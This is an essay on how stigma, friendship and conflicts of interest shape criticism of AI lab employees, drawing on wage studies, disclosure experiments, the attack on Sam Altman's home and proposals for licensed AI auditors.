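Economists have found signs that stigma makes hiring more expensive. Robert Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), imagined two jobs, one writing advertisements for a charity and the other for a product that causes serious illness. If both paid the same, too many people would apply to the charity and too few to the other employer, so the harmful job has to pay more. Frank argued that in a large sample of college graduates, even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the usual measures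 of workers' skills did. He also quoted a railroad executive who complained that recruiting was harder because people still remembered the robber barons.

Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland how immoral they considered various industries, including tobacco, weapons and lending. They then compared the ratings with wages, adjusting for factors such as workers' age and experience. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 7% to 15% more per hour, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. Some of the extra pay could be due to other unpleasant features of the work.

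In *Social stigma and executive compensation* (2018), Novak and Bilinski came closer to isolating the effect of stigma. They found that executives at tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives elsewhere, a premium equal to 24% of average pay. The premium was largest in tobacco and smallest in alcohol. It also seemed to follow public disapproval. It rose at weapons companies after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and was smaller at companies that had improved their image through charity and community work.

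Other researchers disagree about how general this is. *The price of reputation* (Chen, Shen and Wang, 2023) also found higher pay for managers in the same three industries. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* found no significant difference in pay outside the United States, and no lasting harm to directors' careers.

Even if the American figures applied to AI, the richest labs could probably afford them. An offer close to the value of the average Anthropic employee's shares would outweigh a lot of social awkwardness. Stigma might work better on less wealthy labs, or on people who already have enough money. Schneider and colleagues do mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, but newspapers all over the world covered that scandal, and the disapproval of one small community would be much easier to ignore.

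### Who takes the job anyway

A pay premium shows that some people stayed away and others took the job. To find out what kind of people take such jobs, Schneider and colleagues set up a small labour market in a laboratory. They first measured how willing each participant was to lie about a die roll for money, when the lie could hurt another player and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. Participants then competed in groups of six for work advising a client.

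In one version of the job, the advice was honest. In the other, the adviser had to recommend the only harmful option out of ten as the best, which was likely to cost both the client and the malaria fund money. After each round, everyone in the group saw photographs showing who had taken the work. The dishonest job paid more throughout the 15 rounds, and it tended to go to people who had been more willing to lie about the die. Those people were no more likely than others to get work in the market for honest advice.

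A second experiment was more like a choice about whether to work at an AI lab. The number of jobs was fixed, so refusing one left it to somebody else. People who took the harmful job could give up some of their own money to make it less harmful. Someone who cared only about the result should have taken the job and reduced the harm, but people with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid it. Many safety researchers say they work at a lab to reduce the harm.

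The people left doing the harmful job reduced its harm more often than people in a beneficial job increased its benefits, though the researchers had expected them to be the least inclined to improve their job. The researchers weren't sure why, but one possibility is that higher pay made people feel they could afford to be generous. So a lab staffed by people who aren't bothered by criticism might not be as reckless as critics fear.

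These experiments compared harmful work with harmless or beneficial work, so they don't show how much participants were influenced by their own conscience and how much by fear of looking bad. Shaming acts mainly on that fear, so it could affect who works at a lab less than these results suggest, or it could drive away people who have a clear conscience but hate being disliked.

If critics did make lab jobs shameful, they would probably most affect people with friends in the AI safety community. Elmore might not mind, since she doubts that such people influence the companies much. But many of the employees who called for a slowdown in September 2026 were safety researchers. If the fear of being called sellouts had kept them out of the labs, fewer insiders could have supported Jacob Coxon when he spoke out.

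Losing such people could still put pressure on a company that relies on its staff believing in it. Elmore suspects that Anthropic does some things, such as keeping open the option of a pause, mainly to calm its employees' doubts. Shapira suggested using the same leverage without shaming anyone. People Anthropic wanted to hire could jointly demand permission to say publicly that they worked there and that somebody should stop the company. Elmore liked the idea but doubted that Anthropic would honor such conditions, because in her view it had already abandoned earlier safety commitments.

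### Stigma that follows people out

If stigma outlasts the job, it can keep people from leaving. Novak and Bilinski found that executives who left tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years than other departing executives. If half of the others found one, about 24% of those from the stigmatised industries would have. The chief executives of such companies also held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards.

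An AI engineer who resigns probably has much less to fear, because most technology companies would see a few years at OpenAI as an excellent qualification. The risk is greater for someone who wants to move to a safety nonprofit, where a future colleague may have spent years calling lab employees traitors. An employee facing that might stay at the lab, where they are still welcome.

This is the best reason for offering people a way back, as the commenter under Soares's essay wanted to do. But that offer came with demanding conditions. Somebody who wants to leave quietly for a university may not want to denounce their old colleagues or risk being sued. Elmore's offer to help people leave seems easier to accept, but they would have to ask for help from someone who has told them they should be ashamed.

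Former employees have come back to the community without months of ostracism first. Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon became prominent critics after they left, and the community listened to them partly because they had worked inside a lab. No one seems to have published a count of people who left a lab, or turned down a job at one, because others shamed them. Ivan Vendrov and Shaya Zarkesh, who both wrote at length about leaving Anthropic, mainly described their own doubts. Vendrov did get an outside push, from a concerned friend. If the friend had stopped speaking to him when he took the job, he might have stayed longer.

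### Andrew Critch's case against vilification

Some people who are very worried about AI think that treating the labs harshly makes them more dangerous. Andrew Critch, who had worked on extinction risk for about 12 years, argued this in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about one in five and had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but he thought people were attacking OpenAI too much.

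In his view, OpenAI was an easy target because it had released its products widely and said a lot in public about its plans. If critics pile onto the most open company, it and others will learn to say less, and the public will find out less about the risks.

Critch also gave the example of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Meta, whose views he had once found thoughtful even when he disagreed with them. He said that numerous AI safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private, between roughly 2015 and 2020. By 2023, Critch thought that LeCun's public statements on AI safety had become much worse, and that many of LeCun's opponents were partly to blame. He regretted not speaking up earlier, and worried that the same thing would happen with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Dario Amodei.

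This is Critch's impression of LeCun's reasons. LeCun might have become more dismissive even if people had treated him politely, since he disagreed with them and had a company to defend. OpenAI may have been less open than Critch believed, given the secret non-disparagement agreements that became public a year later. But Critch's argument about incentives doesn't depend on either example. A company that gets the same abuse whether or not it admits a problem has less reason to admit the next one.

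Critch wanted more empathy between people who disagreed, and criticism that depended on what a company had done rather than on how easy it was to attack. He wasn't asking people to be gentle with every company. In the same post, he wrote that the US government should probably ban Microsoft from training large AI models at all, because it had released them so recklessly.

Cutting ties with individuals may do similar harm. The OpenAI researcher who objected to the Eichmann comparisons said they followed the forum because they were open to other opinions, and had preordered Soares's book. Compared with a colleague who has never visited the site, someone like that is far more likely to listen to a critic, but also more likely to be hurt by the insults, because they read them.

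Keeping the friendship doesn't guarantee any influence, though. Elmore and the commenter would say that people have stayed friends with lab employees for ten years in the hope of persuading them, while the labs have only become more powerful. That is a fair complaint about friends who never mention the subject, but it is much weaker against those who do, because the people Dungan and Epley studied found such conversations went better than they expected.

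### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate alight but hurting nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Court filings describe writings in which he called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

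ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that the accused man was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and his lawyer's claim that he was suffering from acute psychosis. It also reports that in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Groups that campaign against the AI race condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). His institute is the largest funder of PauseAI, an international group separate from Elmore's American organisation. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people with no connection to AI safety joking about the attack on Reddit and Instagram and offering to pay the suspect's bail.

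The activist group PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events.

Months earlier, he had also told the producers of a podcast that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026). He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company. In a recorded interview, however, the suspect said such an attack was not practical and "not worth it".

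He had clearly come across warnings about extinction, and prosecutors say he wrote about them himself. Nobody has shown that a particular article, speech or insult led him to act, or how much his mental illness had to do with it. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes two people who have studied these movements and disagree about the connection. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued that anxious young followers can become radicalised when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force.

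The case is weak evidence about the effects of shaming ordinary employees, because the alleged target was a famous chief executive and the suspect seems to have been afraid of extinction, which lab leaders themselves have warned about. An earlier incident is more worrying for staff. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Elmore had previously expelled him from PauseAI because he wanted to break the law in protests. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

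Talk of punishment probably carries more risk than talk of danger. Elmore has written about a future in which the public realises how reckless the labs were and wants something like the Nuremberg trials for those responsible. She told Shapira she opposed vigilante justice and wanted lab employees to imagine such a trial so that they would leave now. Shapira said nobody could accuse her of encouraging vigilantes, but he was uneasy about telling people to expect a sudden or brutal reckoning. He preferred to persuade lawmakers to ban the work and punish only those who later broke the ban.

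### When fear of violence silences critics

The fear of inspiring an attack can also discourage criticism that has nothing to do with violence. Just after someone attacked the house where Sam Altman lives with his husband and young son, Altman suggested that a negative profile of him in The New Yorker, published earlier that week, may have played a role, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). He added that people's fear and anxiety about AI was justified. But profiling the head of a powerful company is part of a magazine's job, and journalists could hardly write about such people if they had to avoid anything that might upset an unstable reader.

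PauseAI complained that a few commentators were using the attack to make peaceful campaigners look like extremists. Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meet members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. One of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that some members were worried about being associated with it. People who already find it awkward to criticise a friend's employer now have another respectable reason to keep quiet.

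Elmore was frightened by some of the comments she received after Weiss-Blatt linked PauseAI to the attack. She pointed out that if warning people about AI can inspire violence against executives, then accusing her of inspiring violence can put her in danger too. She is right, and applied consistently, the argument would rule out criticising the labs' critics as well as the labs. A narrower rule against threats, sharing home addresses and language that treats people as enemies to be destroyed would still allow somebody to tell a friend that her work is reckless.

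PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the suspect had found two such groups but joined neither. He had introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he got a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule was sensible, but it may have meant that nobody there had a chance to talk him out of violence.

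## Which norms and rules could make criticism ordinary

Telling a friend that her job at a lab is harmful would be much easier if you both thought such criticism was normal. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and to show disapproval of anyone who doesn't, through anything from gossip to ostracism.

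Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, sets out the exact conditions. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members

- know the rule and the situations it applies to, and
- prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them.

A group follows a norm only if enough of its members think the others follow it too, so a norm can exist while nobody acts on it. In Oregon in the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. AI safety may likewise have many people who would question a friend's job at a lab if they thought others did.

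In many friendships, the rule now seems to be not to raise criticism of a friend's work at an AI lab. For that to change, people would have to see others raise such criticism and stop expecting punishment for raising it themselves. Neither change would affect Holly Elmore, who criticises lab employees whatever other people do. Nor would either change help someone whose friendships have kept them from forming a criticism at all.

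Praising criticism in general is unlikely to be enough. Bicchieri later worked with UNICEF on practices such as child marriage. A review of her book *Norms in the Wild* explains that telling families about the benefits of later marriage usually isn't enough, because a family that waits while its neighbours don't may find it harder to marry off its daughter. It also matters whose disapproval people fear. A new mother deciding whether to breastfeed may care most about her mother-in-law's opinion. Ana, who was wondering whether to tell Ben to leave his lab, probably cares more about what Ben, their mutual friends and whoever might hire her next think than about whether many strangers approve of frankness.

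### A conversation between friends

Oliver Habryka and levin both opposed Eevee's request to leave people's careers alone. They want critics to say what worries them and listen to the answer. Habryka also warns critics not to imply that everyone else agrees with them, which is especially useful advice.

If Ana tells Ben that everyone thinks he should quit, she is warning him that he will be punished if he stays. He might give in or resent it without considering whether his work is dangerous. If she speaks only for herself, he can disagree with her without worrying about the rest of their friends.

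*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), which prompted a commenter to propose shunning lab staff, advises people to state their real worry plainly and says they can do so politely. Soares thinks listeners notice embarrassment and take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. In his view, someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone should say so, instead of saying that terrorists might misuse AI. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

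His main evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the about seven national security professionals they asked to endorse it, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Ben would also have to resign if he agreed with the book, while a security expert wouldn't.

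Soares admits that some of the evidence is ambiguous. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. Soares says the veto fits either explanation.

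One reader noticed that the statements Soares recommended tended to use "I", which left listeners free to disagree, while the ones he disliked told them what "we can all agree" on. Another thought it a mistake to present a contested claim as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether you think they are idiots, and find it harder to ask why you believe the claim. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. But he also suggested asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of the labs don't, which comes close to the appeal to consensus that Habryka warns against. That question may work on a sceptical politician, but it is less likely to work on Ben, who already works for the head of a lab.

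Suppose Ana and Ben are walking home from dinner. "I've wanted to tell you this for a while," Ana says. "I think training bigger models makes a catastrophe more likely, and I wish you were doing something else." Ben asks whether all their friends think so. "I don't know. I'm only telling you what I think. Why do you think it's worth doing?" He says if he left, someone less careful would replace him. She asks whether being careful has changed anything this year. He says it did once, when he persuaded his team to repeat a safety test before a launch. "I didn't know that," Ana says. "What would make you leave?" Ben isn't sure. She asks whether they can talk about it again in six months. He agrees, if she'll also think about what would change her mind.

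Ana criticised the job without guessing why Ben took it. She also learned something in his favour, although one repeated test may not convince her that he should stay. Agreeing on a date is useful because people can dodge a norm without openly breaking it. Friends can avoid criticism, for example, by never talking about work. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and expect a favour in return.

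This approach mainly addresses Ana's fear of losing Ben. Dungan and Epley's experiments give some reason to expect the conversation to go better than she fears, although the complaints they studied were milder. But the conversation won't change what other people expect, because nobody else saw it. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour last longer for this reason. If Ana and Ben are both willing, they could tell their friends that they had the conversation and are still on good terms.

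### Invitations from lab staff

Ben could also invite criticism in advance by writing on his forum profile that anyone who thinks his work is harmful should tell him, and that he won't hold it against them. Then neither Ana nor people who know him less well would have to guess whether he would consider such criticism rude.

Anyone can write this, including people who don't mean it. Victims of abuse in the group houses that Ozzie Gooen described had a similar invitation, but few trusted it. Ben's invitation would be more convincing if others could see what happened to those who accepted it. He could publish the best objection he has received, with the critic's permission, and explain what he did about it. No one seems to have tested whether such invitations work on lab staff and their friends.

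Effective altruists have tried something similar on a larger scale by offering prizes for criticism of their movement. A commenter on Gooen's essay thought these contests had serious flaws. The judges are usually effective altruists, so outsiders suspect them of choosing criticism they are comfortable with. Most entrants receive nothing, and the large prizes can look like an attempt to recruit underpaid academics from other fields. The commenter also warned that people who say they love criticism won't necessarily change their minds because of it. Ben's invitation costs nothing and has no judges, but critics will still lose interest if he thanks everyone and never changes anything.

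Another commenter wanted the community to criticise only ideas and actions, not people, and to mention the person's good qualities too. This is a sensible default, and it would allow everything Ana said, since taking a job is an action. But it would be a poor rule for judging a chief executive who has repeatedly misled his staff, because people need to know whether they can trust him.

### Support for people who speak in public

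Ben can promise not to punish Ana, but his employer could still punish him for speaking out himself. Since Jacob Coxon's resignation, employees have had more examples to follow. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, also released interviews with current and former lab employees about whether AI could cause human extinction.

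Most of the people in such interviews have already left their labs. Zvi says this is mainly because of cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. It may also be partly because the most worried people are the most likely to quit. Employees who mostly hear criticism from people who have resigned could easily conclude that critics don't last long at a lab. An engineer who criticises her employer and still works there a year later would do more to change that belief than another resignation.

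Supporters could praise such people publicly, as Ishual and Bagiński proposed, or offer them legal help and another job if their employer fires them. Supporters could afford to replace a year's salary, but not $10 million in Anthropic shares. They could also show critics that speaking up was worthwhile. Zvi quotes a magazine interview in which Soares says he arranged to meet one member of Congress after the Coxon news, and about six came in with frantic questions.

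Legal protection for critics could reduce the risk of retaliation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that protections for AI whistleblowers might win large majorities from both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Such a law would help most against firing, which friends can do little to prevent. It would probably do more for an employee who reports a hidden safety failure than for one who thinks the whole company should close, and it could not stop colleagues from excluding a critic socially.

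### How much proof a critic needs

Some people keep quiet because they can't prove what they suspect. Under a LessWrong post about Greenpeace, the author and a reader disagreed about how much proof to ask of critics. The author wanted the community to be readier to treat some organisations as enemies while staying polite to them. The reader held that anyone who publishes something likely to make people think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources, as a journalist would. The author refused and preferred to rely on courtesy, arguing that a community that demands sources only for criticism will end up thinking too well of everyone.

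The reader replied that strict sourcing improves criticism without making it gentler, and would have accepted an attack on Greenpeace twice as harsh if the author had backed up every claim.

Suppose people in AI safety know 100 true facts about a lab, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable. Public sources exist for 40 of the favourable facts, because the lab advertises them, but for only 25 of the unfavourable ones. If only critics have to cite sources, people can post 50 favourable facts and 25 unfavourable ones, so two thirds of what others read is favourable. If praise needs sources too, the figures are 40 and 25, which is still 62% favourable. The author is right that strict sourcing creates a bias, but in this example, applying it equally to praise would remove only a little of that bias.

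But a source proved useful when the two later disagreed about whether LessWrong had supported OpenAI. The reader linked to an old discussion of the company, and the author pointed out that its most popular answer encouraged people who took safety seriously to consider working there. The reader noted that the second most popular answer also gave a reason to think that OpenAI would do more harm than good. They never agreed, but anyone who opened the link could see that the answers were mixed.

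Under a better rule, critics would say whether they saw something themselves, heard it from someone they can't name, or worked it out from public facts, so readers could decide how much weight to give each claim. People could ask questions without giving a source, as "Taurus", the man in Berkeley who wondered what Anthropic had promised its investors, could have done.

Nobody appears to have compared forums with different standards to see which gets more or better criticism. In principle, a clear standard helps people afraid of being unfair, because they know in advance how much evidence they need. It does less for people afraid of losing a friend, since Ben may be even more upset by a well-sourced article about his team.

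### Disclosing a personal tie

People who advise the public or decide who gets money also need to deal with their own ties, usually by disclosing them. Casey Newton's fiancé started work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, when the two were already a couple. Platformer's *Ethics policy* says that he found the job independently and that Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when he applied. He won't be a source for Newton or tell him anything confidential about the company. They live together and share household expenses, but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton owns no shares in individual companies.

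Newton emails this disclosure to every new subscriber and links to it from his home page and every edition. He also links to it at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column doesn't mention Anthropic. The disclosure is thorough, and it makes sense to include competitors because he could help his fiancé's employer by being harsh about OpenAI. But he still covers Anthropic, as he more or less has to if he writes about technology companies. Readers must work out how far to discount what he writes, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

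Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. The coins in a jar were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimators were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the estimators guessed too high suggested $20.16 on average if the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 if they did.

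A hidden conflict raised the advice by $3.68 compared with advice from people who had no conflict, and a disclosed one raised it by $7.68, so disclosure roughly doubled the bias. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

The researchers suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the listener, and they may exaggerate more to make up for how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. A reviewer who begins by saying that her best friend works at Anthropic might then feel freer to be generous to the company.

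These advisers were students motivated by a few dollars, but Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, found something similar with friendship. They asked 56 experienced company directors to imagine sitting on the board of a biotechnology company. The chief executive would get a bonus if profits rose by about $10 million, and the only way to save that much was to cut research, which could help competitors to catch up. Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* gives the results:

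| What directors imagined | Average cut to research | Share willing to cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship with the chief executive | $3.53 million | 6% |
| A friendship they had not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
| A friendship they had disclosed | $9.71 million | 62% |

With fewer than 20 directors in each row, the exact percentages aren't reliable, and the friendships were imaginary. The researchers thought disclosing the friendship made directors feel they had a moral licence to reward the chief executive, according to The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014). In a second experiment, business students playing shareholders were also more likely to agree with the cuts when they knew about the friendship, apparently because they took the disclosure as a reason to trust the directors.

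The effect may depend on what people are used to. Norman, Rose and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nonprofit directors (*Director Friendships With The CEO*, 2020). Those who had never served on a company board were less willing to help a chief executive who was a friend than one who wasn't, and disclosing the friendship didn't make them more willing. Those who had also served on company boards behaved like the company directors. Many AI safety evaluators work at nonprofits but learned the job at a lab, so they could respond like either group.

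Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would benefit only if the other person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people took the advice if the adviser didn't disclose this interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but turning it down would have looked like an accusation.

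While he ran Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky used to open meetings by mentioning his wife's job. This was honest, but a junior colleague who then disagreed with him about Anthropic might have seemed to be calling him biased. In the experiments, people resisted bad advice better if they had time to think, could decide in private, or learned about the conflict of interest secretly from somebody other than the adviser. A funder could therefore list its staff's ties in a document that everybody reads beforehand, then have colleagues write down their views before the person with the tie speaks.

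Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when listeners can punish bad advisers or learn from repeated feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Most biased doctors believe their own advice. Bias is probably even harder to detect in AI safety. If an evaluator underrates the danger of a model because she likes the people who trained it, she will believe her own assessment, and it may take years for anyone to find out that it was wrong.

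Disclosure works better on ties that people can avoid. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded them for misleading the other person. 63% accepted the scheme when they could keep their choice secret, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. In a later experiment with university alumni, the figures were 39% and 16%. Many evaluators would probably give up shareholdings and consulting fees if they had to publish them, but they are unlikely to end a marriage or an old friendship to avoid disclosing it.

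Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice more when they also had advice from someone without a conflict of interest, but only under nearly perfect conditions. Both advisers' interests had to be clear, the bias had to be obvious, and people had to receive both pieces of advice at once. So for an important report on a lab, it would be worth publishing an assessment by someone with no ties to the lab alongside one by someone who knows it well.

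### Why stepping aside is difficult

Recusal goes further than disclosure, because the person with the conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. If a grantmaker's wife works at a lab, someone else decides whether to fund the lab's critics. This deals with both conscious reluctance to upset someone and unconscious bias. The difficulty is finding someone else qualified to decide.

In early 2023, a commenter on the EA Forum explained why this is hard in Berkeley. People who care about AI safety move there to be near others in the field, and those who have been around longest often run research organisations or make grants at Open Philanthropy. They work in the same offices, go to the same parties and have little time to meet anybody else, so some of them end up dating. The commenter thought that if Open Philanthropy refused to fund any organisation with a tie to its staff, many grantmakers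 couldn't date anyone they knew.

The same discussion included a list of Open Philanthropy's public grants of at least $1 million for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022. The grants total about $51 million, and nearly two thirds of that went to Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, both in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy would have found it hard to avoid funding friends without also excluding much of the field.

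Suppose a funder has four people who understand technical AI safety, and each is friends with half of the applicants. If the friendships were spread randomly, all four would have to step aside from one application in 16, and another four in 16 would have only one person left to judge them. But the four probably have many friends in common. If they all had the same friends, nobody would be left to judge half of the applications.

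A rule that covered only partners, relatives and housemates would be far easier to follow. If each of the four had such a tie to one applicant in 20, again at random, about 81% of applications would still have all four available, and nearly all the rest would have three. But the rule would leave out ordinary friendships, which Bryan Caplan thinks corrupt judgement more than money does. A funder could use this rule to decide who must step aside, and also ask people to disclose close friendships in writing.

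The commenter also considered letting people in other places hand out some of the money, but suspected that funders would pick current grantees to do it. The commenter thought the deeper question was whether so much of the field should live and work in one place, and wasn't sure of the answer. If a few grantmakers moved to another city, they would miss some useful gossip about who does good work, but they would also lose some of the friendships that make it hard to say no.

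### People whose job is to criticise

Rob Wiblin argues that more people should hold AI companies to account, including employees who object from the inside, investigative journalists, experts who can explain what a company did wrong, and campaigners who publicize it. He thinks this work has achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and events now move too fast to wait for new laws every time.

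Wiblin's example is Anthropic's draft federal law. Under the draft, the government could have stopped a dangerous training run only by persuading one court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Dario Amodei admitted the company could have handled it better. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but Wiblin says it still wasn't offering to let states halt training. So public criticism led to a partial concession from the lab with the closest ties to its critics.

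Wiblin has those ties too, since 80,000 Hours has sent people to work at Anthropic. But his audience expects him to give his opinion, which makes it much easier for him to criticise the company. A professional critic's colleagues also criticise every day and would think less of her if she stopped, so both of the expectations Bicchieri describes favour speaking.

The Midas Project is one organisation that employs such people. Leighton Woodhouse, in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, calls it an AI industry watchdog and says his job there is making YouTube videos. His first was about AI researchers who take extinction seriously. People can do this kind of work without friends at the labs, but they often need such friends to find out what a lab is hiding.

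Professional critics have biases too. A watchdog that found nothing wrong for two years would struggle to raise money, so its staff have a reason to see scandals in ordinary mistakes. They can also become friends with people at the labs, particularly if those people are their sources. But if an evaluator is too kind to a lab and a watchdog is too harsh, readers can at least compare their evidence, which they can't do if everyone has the same bias.

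On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The agreement is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January. Auditors are supposed to be neutral, but nobody seems to have published any rule about their personal ties to the people they will audit. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, a requirement that doesn't cover friendships.

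The history of financial auditing suggests that how auditors are paid also matters. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold them lucrative consulting services, which a critical audit could have put at risk. An AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the same conflict of interest, even if she knows no one at the lab.

Congress could deal with both problems by deciding who can audit AI companies. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which a federal agency would license independent auditors and the leading AI companies would have to hire one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own rules. The draft didn't require companies to act on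 the auditors' advice, though one of Trahan's aides said the final version would. The bill had not become law by early December.

A licence could bar auditors from inspecting a company if they own shares in it, have a partner or housemate who works there, or have worked there themselves in the past two years. It should not ban friendships with employees, because that would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model and leave the work to accountants who have never studied AI.
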